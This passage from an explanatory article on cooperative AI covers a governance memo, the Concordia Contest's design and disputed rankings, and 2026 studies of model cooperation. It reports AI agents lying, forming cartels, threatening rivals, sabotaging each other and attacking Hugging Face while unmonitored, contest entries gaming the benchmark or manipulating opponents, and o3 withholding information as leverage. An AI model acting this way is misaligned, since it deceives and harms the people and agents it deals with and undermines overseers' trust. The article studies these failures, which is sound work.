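Finally, he warns that training against one kind of failure can cause another. Agents that learn to work well in teams may join a group in wrongdoing, while agents that learn to resist manipulation may become ruthless. Anthropic reported that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business, and partly blamed training meant to help it resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model, which Anthropic trained without that material and some of the business training. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with conflicting instructions about the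 same software project sabotaged each other's work. The warning is perhaps Anderson's most useful point, because a developer that tests only for collusion could make conflict more likely without noticing.

In September 2026, the foundation published a memo on governing such systems, based on a workshop that it held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, an announcement by its policy manager Marta Bieńkiewicz, lists five areas for action:

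- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs and keep registers of models, so that people can trace who is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which AI systems act.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
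- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

Much of this develops proposals in the 2025 report. The memo is mainly about agents that different organisations build and run, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all OpenAI's. OpenAI would have learned little from a public register. Monitoring might have caught the agents earlier, but OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for those tests.

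## How well do language model agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners?

Smith helped to run a test of how well agents cooperate before Hammond and colleagues called for such tests. The Concordia Contest, held in autumn 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, challenged programmers to build an agent that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. The official page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, lists Smith first among 14 organisers from the foundation, Google DeepMind and several universities. Smith and colleagues published the results at NeurIPS a year later.

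### Why test with strangers?

*The Concordia Contest*, the organisers' summary of their plan for the NeurIPS contest, says that people will increasingly send personal AI agents to deal with other people and their agents. Such an agent can't choose whom it meets. An agent that cooperates well with one familiar partner may only have learned that partner's habits.

Machine learning researchers guard against this kind of mistake by testing a system on examples that were not in its training data. Smith and colleagues tested cooperation the same way. The teams practised on published scenarios for about two months, but their final scores came from 14 scenarios the organisers had held back.

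A scenario can be unfamiliar because of its rules or its other players, so the organisers varied the two separately. The substrate is the rules and dynamics of the simulated world, excluding the agents. The focal agent is the one being tested, and the background population is the other agents it meets. The organisers wrote these background agents to follow recognisable human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only with those who cooperate back.

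### Residents and visitors

The number of copies of the focal agent taking part also varied. Suppose five flatmates share a kitchen. All want it clean, but each would rather somebody else cleaned it.

In a resident test, copies of the focal agent are the majority. Four of the flatmates are copies, and the fifth is a background agent that never cleans. The test measures whether the four can keep the kitchen clean and get the fifth to help, or give up one by one. If the fifth is willing to clean, it measures whether the arrangement lasts.

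In a visitor test, the focal agent is in the minority. One copy of it moves in with four background agents who already have a rule that whoever cooks also cleans. The focal agent has to notice and follow the rule.

An agent can cooperate well with copies of itself and badly with unfamiliar partners. For example, if an agent always proposes a weekly cooking rota, four copies sharing a flat will agree on it immediately. But a single copy that insists on the rota in a flat where the cooking rule already works will only start arguments. A developer who tested the agent only with its own copies would miss this problem.

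### The five substrates

Concordia, the software behind the contest, works like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it wants to say or do. A language model acting as game master decides what happens, and another model-based component turns the outcome into points for each agent. The organisers designed the environments so that an agent would usually need to find mutual gains to score well. This let them use an agent's own score as a measure of its cooperation.

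In one substrate, friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly. In another, fruit merchants haggle over prices. In a third, contestants on a reality show talk to each other and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. In a fourth, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while trying to keep their own villagers' support.

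The fifth substrate is a labour dispute. Each day, every worker decides whether to strike or work. Those who work earn the day's wages. If enough workers strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, including those of the workers who didn't strike. Each worker is therefore tempted to leave the striking to others, but if they all do that, there is no pay rise.

The cast also includes a labour organiser and the boss, and wage cuts add to the pressure. Because the dispute lasts several days, workers can see who broke the strike and change their plans. A good agent has to work out whether striking is worthwhile, win over hesitant colleagues and discourage strike-breaking.

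The workers gain at the boss's expense. If the workers were rival shops agreeing to hold out for higher prices, Hammond and colleagues would call their agreement collusion. So a high score shows that an agent is good at cooperating, but its cooperation may still harm others.

### Why every team used the same model

Every team's agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The teams submitted only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and select what to put in the model's instructions. The organisers limited how often an agent could call the model at each step.

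This meant that a rich team couldn't win by paying for a better model, and that differences in score came from the teams' code. It also kept the contest affordable. Smith and colleagues compared Gemma with other models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that Gemma performed best for its cost.

The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, looked for common ground between the other agents while considering its own expected profit. The third-place agent scored the potential loss of each possible action from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the smallest expected loss.

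### What the contest found

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Smith and colleagues rescaled the points agents earned so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Agents scored 0.426 on average, which reflects points earned rather than how often they cooperated. Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9.

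Before the contest, the designers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected agents to need. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from the organisers' baseline, a preset "rational agent". The worst agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

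Smith and colleagues take these losses as a sign that the contest tested cooperation. That is only partly convincing, because anything that makes a scenario harder will lower the scores. The labels also overlap with the substrates. In the paper's descriptions, for example, coordination appears only under the pub game, so it's hard to know whether agents struggled with coordination or with something else about that game.

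It is not always clear whether an agent that fails to cooperate does so deliberately. Participants often found that their agents said one thing and did another. An agent that promises to strike and then goes to work may be betraying its partners deliberately, or it may be running on a small model that has lost track of the conversation.

### Did 15 entries beat the baseline, or only five?

In March 2025, Smith wrote in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* that 15 submissions had done better than the best baseline agent. The later paper found that only five performed significantly better than the rational agent.

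The paper's main ranking uses Elo, the rating system from chess, and puts 15 entries above the rational agent baseline, but some of the leads are tiny. The 15th entry was rated 1480 and the rational agent 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a three-point lead means winning about 50.4% of the time. Even the top entry, at 1588, would be expected to win only about 65% of its comparisons with the rational agent.

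The count of five comes from a separate statistical analysis of the agents' scores, which accounted for some scenarios being harder than others. That count is the better measure of whether a team's code helped. Most entries did about as well as the rational agent or significantly worse.

The order near the top was also unstable. After the main phase, the five leading entries and the rational agent played one another in a final. In2AI Megamind had the highest Elo rating in the main phase but the lowest in the final, below even the rational agent. Cha's agent won the final, but its place in the main phase ranges from 2nd to 13th depending on how the results are combined. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents ranked highest under every ranking method, but their tables support this only for the final, not for the main phase.

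### Did the rankings reward spite?

A contest's prizes can also distort behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist trained at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the problem in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a July 2026 post from the Cooperative AI Foundation. If entrants play against the same rivals they are ranked against, they can improve their rank by making a rival do worse. An entrant may even benefit from giving up a few points if that makes a rival lose many more. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, having each agent play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own.

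Oesterheld doesn't mention the Concordia Contest. There was little reason for spite in its main phase, because the entries met background agents written by the organisers, and hurting those agents did nothing to a rival team's score. In the final, however, the leading entries played each other while competing for first place. Spite is most useful when there are few players, and the final had only six. Splitting them up would have left each agent with about three opponents, too few for a reliable ranking.

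There is no evidence that spite decided the result, and the winner described its strategy as cooperative. But at least one team did not treat the contest as a test of cooperation. It called the setting "zero-sum" and built an agent named peace_agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning.

### How much can one contest show?

One of the limits that Smith and colleagues list is possible overfitting. Participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to the situations they knew. The low scores may therefore reflect how the teams prepared more than what language models can do. However, the contest was meant to expose this weakness, since an agent that cooperates only in situations it has practiced isn't ready for unfamiliar partners.

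The 14 scenarios were all in text and covered only a small part of social life. Participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted their comparisons. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey, 14 said they had been short of computing power.

The biggest limitation is the reliance on one small model, which sometimes produced nonsense. Its weaknesses may not carry over to stronger models. More recently, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents built on the most advanced models available could steer other agents' decisions.

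Smith had also helped to write a standard for judging such tests, as third of six authors on *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists 46 criteria for a good AI benchmark, based on earlier research and interviews with more than 20 people who build, use or rely on benchmarks. It asks developers to define what they are testing, explain how to interpret the scores, publish working code and keep it up to date. It also asks for the scores of humans and of random guessing, so that readers can tell what counts as a good score.

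Of the 24 benchmarks they scored, 14 had neither run the same model several times nor reported how uncertain the results were. Without that information, users can't tell a real difference between models from noise. The gap between 15 entries and five shows how much this can matter.

The contest paper reports uncertainty, states its limits and comes with the code and the submitted agents. But it doesn't compare the agents with humans or random choices, so it can't show whether 0.426 is far below what people would achieve. Publishing the scenarios lets others check the results, but the scenarios may also end up in future models' training data.

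Reuel and colleagues also want benchmarks to resist gaming, where an entrant raises its score without improving the skill being tested. They left this out of their scoring because it is hard for outsiders to check. Two teams tried to exploit the contest's design. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock switched strategy depending on whether it seemed to be in a resident or a visitor test. Despite these tricks, they came only 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents in the main Elo ranking.

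A benchmark could meet all 46 criteria and still not measure what it claims to. Reuel and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in each field, and it is particularly difficult for cooperation. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, results from simple games may not carry over to real life, but in complex scenarios it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. The contest has the second problem. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models in simpler settings, where the causes of failure are easier to see.

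### Do newer models cooperate better?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, play four classic games that reward selfishness. They told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played just once, the newer ones almost always chose the selfish option, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

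The newer models had been told to look after themselves, and selfishness is the rational choice in a single round of these games, so this doesn't show that they are bad at cooperating. It is more useful to test them under rules that give selfish players a reason to cooperate, and Tewolde and colleagues tried several. In the table, 0 is the result if everybody is selfish and 1 if everybody cooperates.

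| Rule added to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Play the same partner repeatedly | 0.587 |
| Change partners, and see each new partner's recent record | 0.321 |
| Change partners, and also see the records of their past partners | 0.227 |
| Let a mediator choose for those who agree to it | 0.695 |
| Sign contracts with payments that depend on actions | 0.801 |

Contracts worked best because they can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under a contract that makes any defector give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting still earns 1 because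 the two transfers cancel out.

The models did poorly when their partners changed, and these results are the most relevant to Smith's contest. More information about the past made the results worse, even though a stranger's record should help an agent decide whom to trust. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

Emanuel Tewolde, who also took part in the Concordia Contest, warns against reading too much into the ranking of the rules. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the study tried only one or two versions of each rule, and that the agents had no way to agree on what a bad record should mean, so a better reputation system might do much better.

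Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. The average score fell to 0.021 without any added rule, but rose above 0.99 with repeated play, mediation or contracts. The selection pressures that worried Hammond and colleagues can therefore favour cooperation if the rules reward it.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied agents that had no incentive to be selfish. Ten copies of one model each held different information and needed pieces from the others to finish their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximise the group's earnings.

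Some models still did badly. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time. The less capable o3-mini managed 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 79%. General ability had no clear link to performance across the eight models tested, but eight models are too few to rule out a link in either direction.

To tell unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers then automated half of the exchange. o3 reached 95% of the ideal when software answered every request, so it knew how to ask for information and finish its tasks, but it reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. Its written reasoning also suggests that it was unwilling. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A small bonus for sharing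 nearly tripled its output.

The evidence that o3-mini failed to cooperate is weaker. It also did badly when software made the requests, reaching only 17%, which Yadav and colleagues count as a failure to cooperate. But it had answered about 95% of requests truthfully in the ordinary game, so perhaps it couldn't handle the large number of automatic requests.

Each agent in the experiment worked only with copies of itself. The results show that even identical agents with a shared goal can fail to help each other, but not how o3 would treat an unfamiliar partner.
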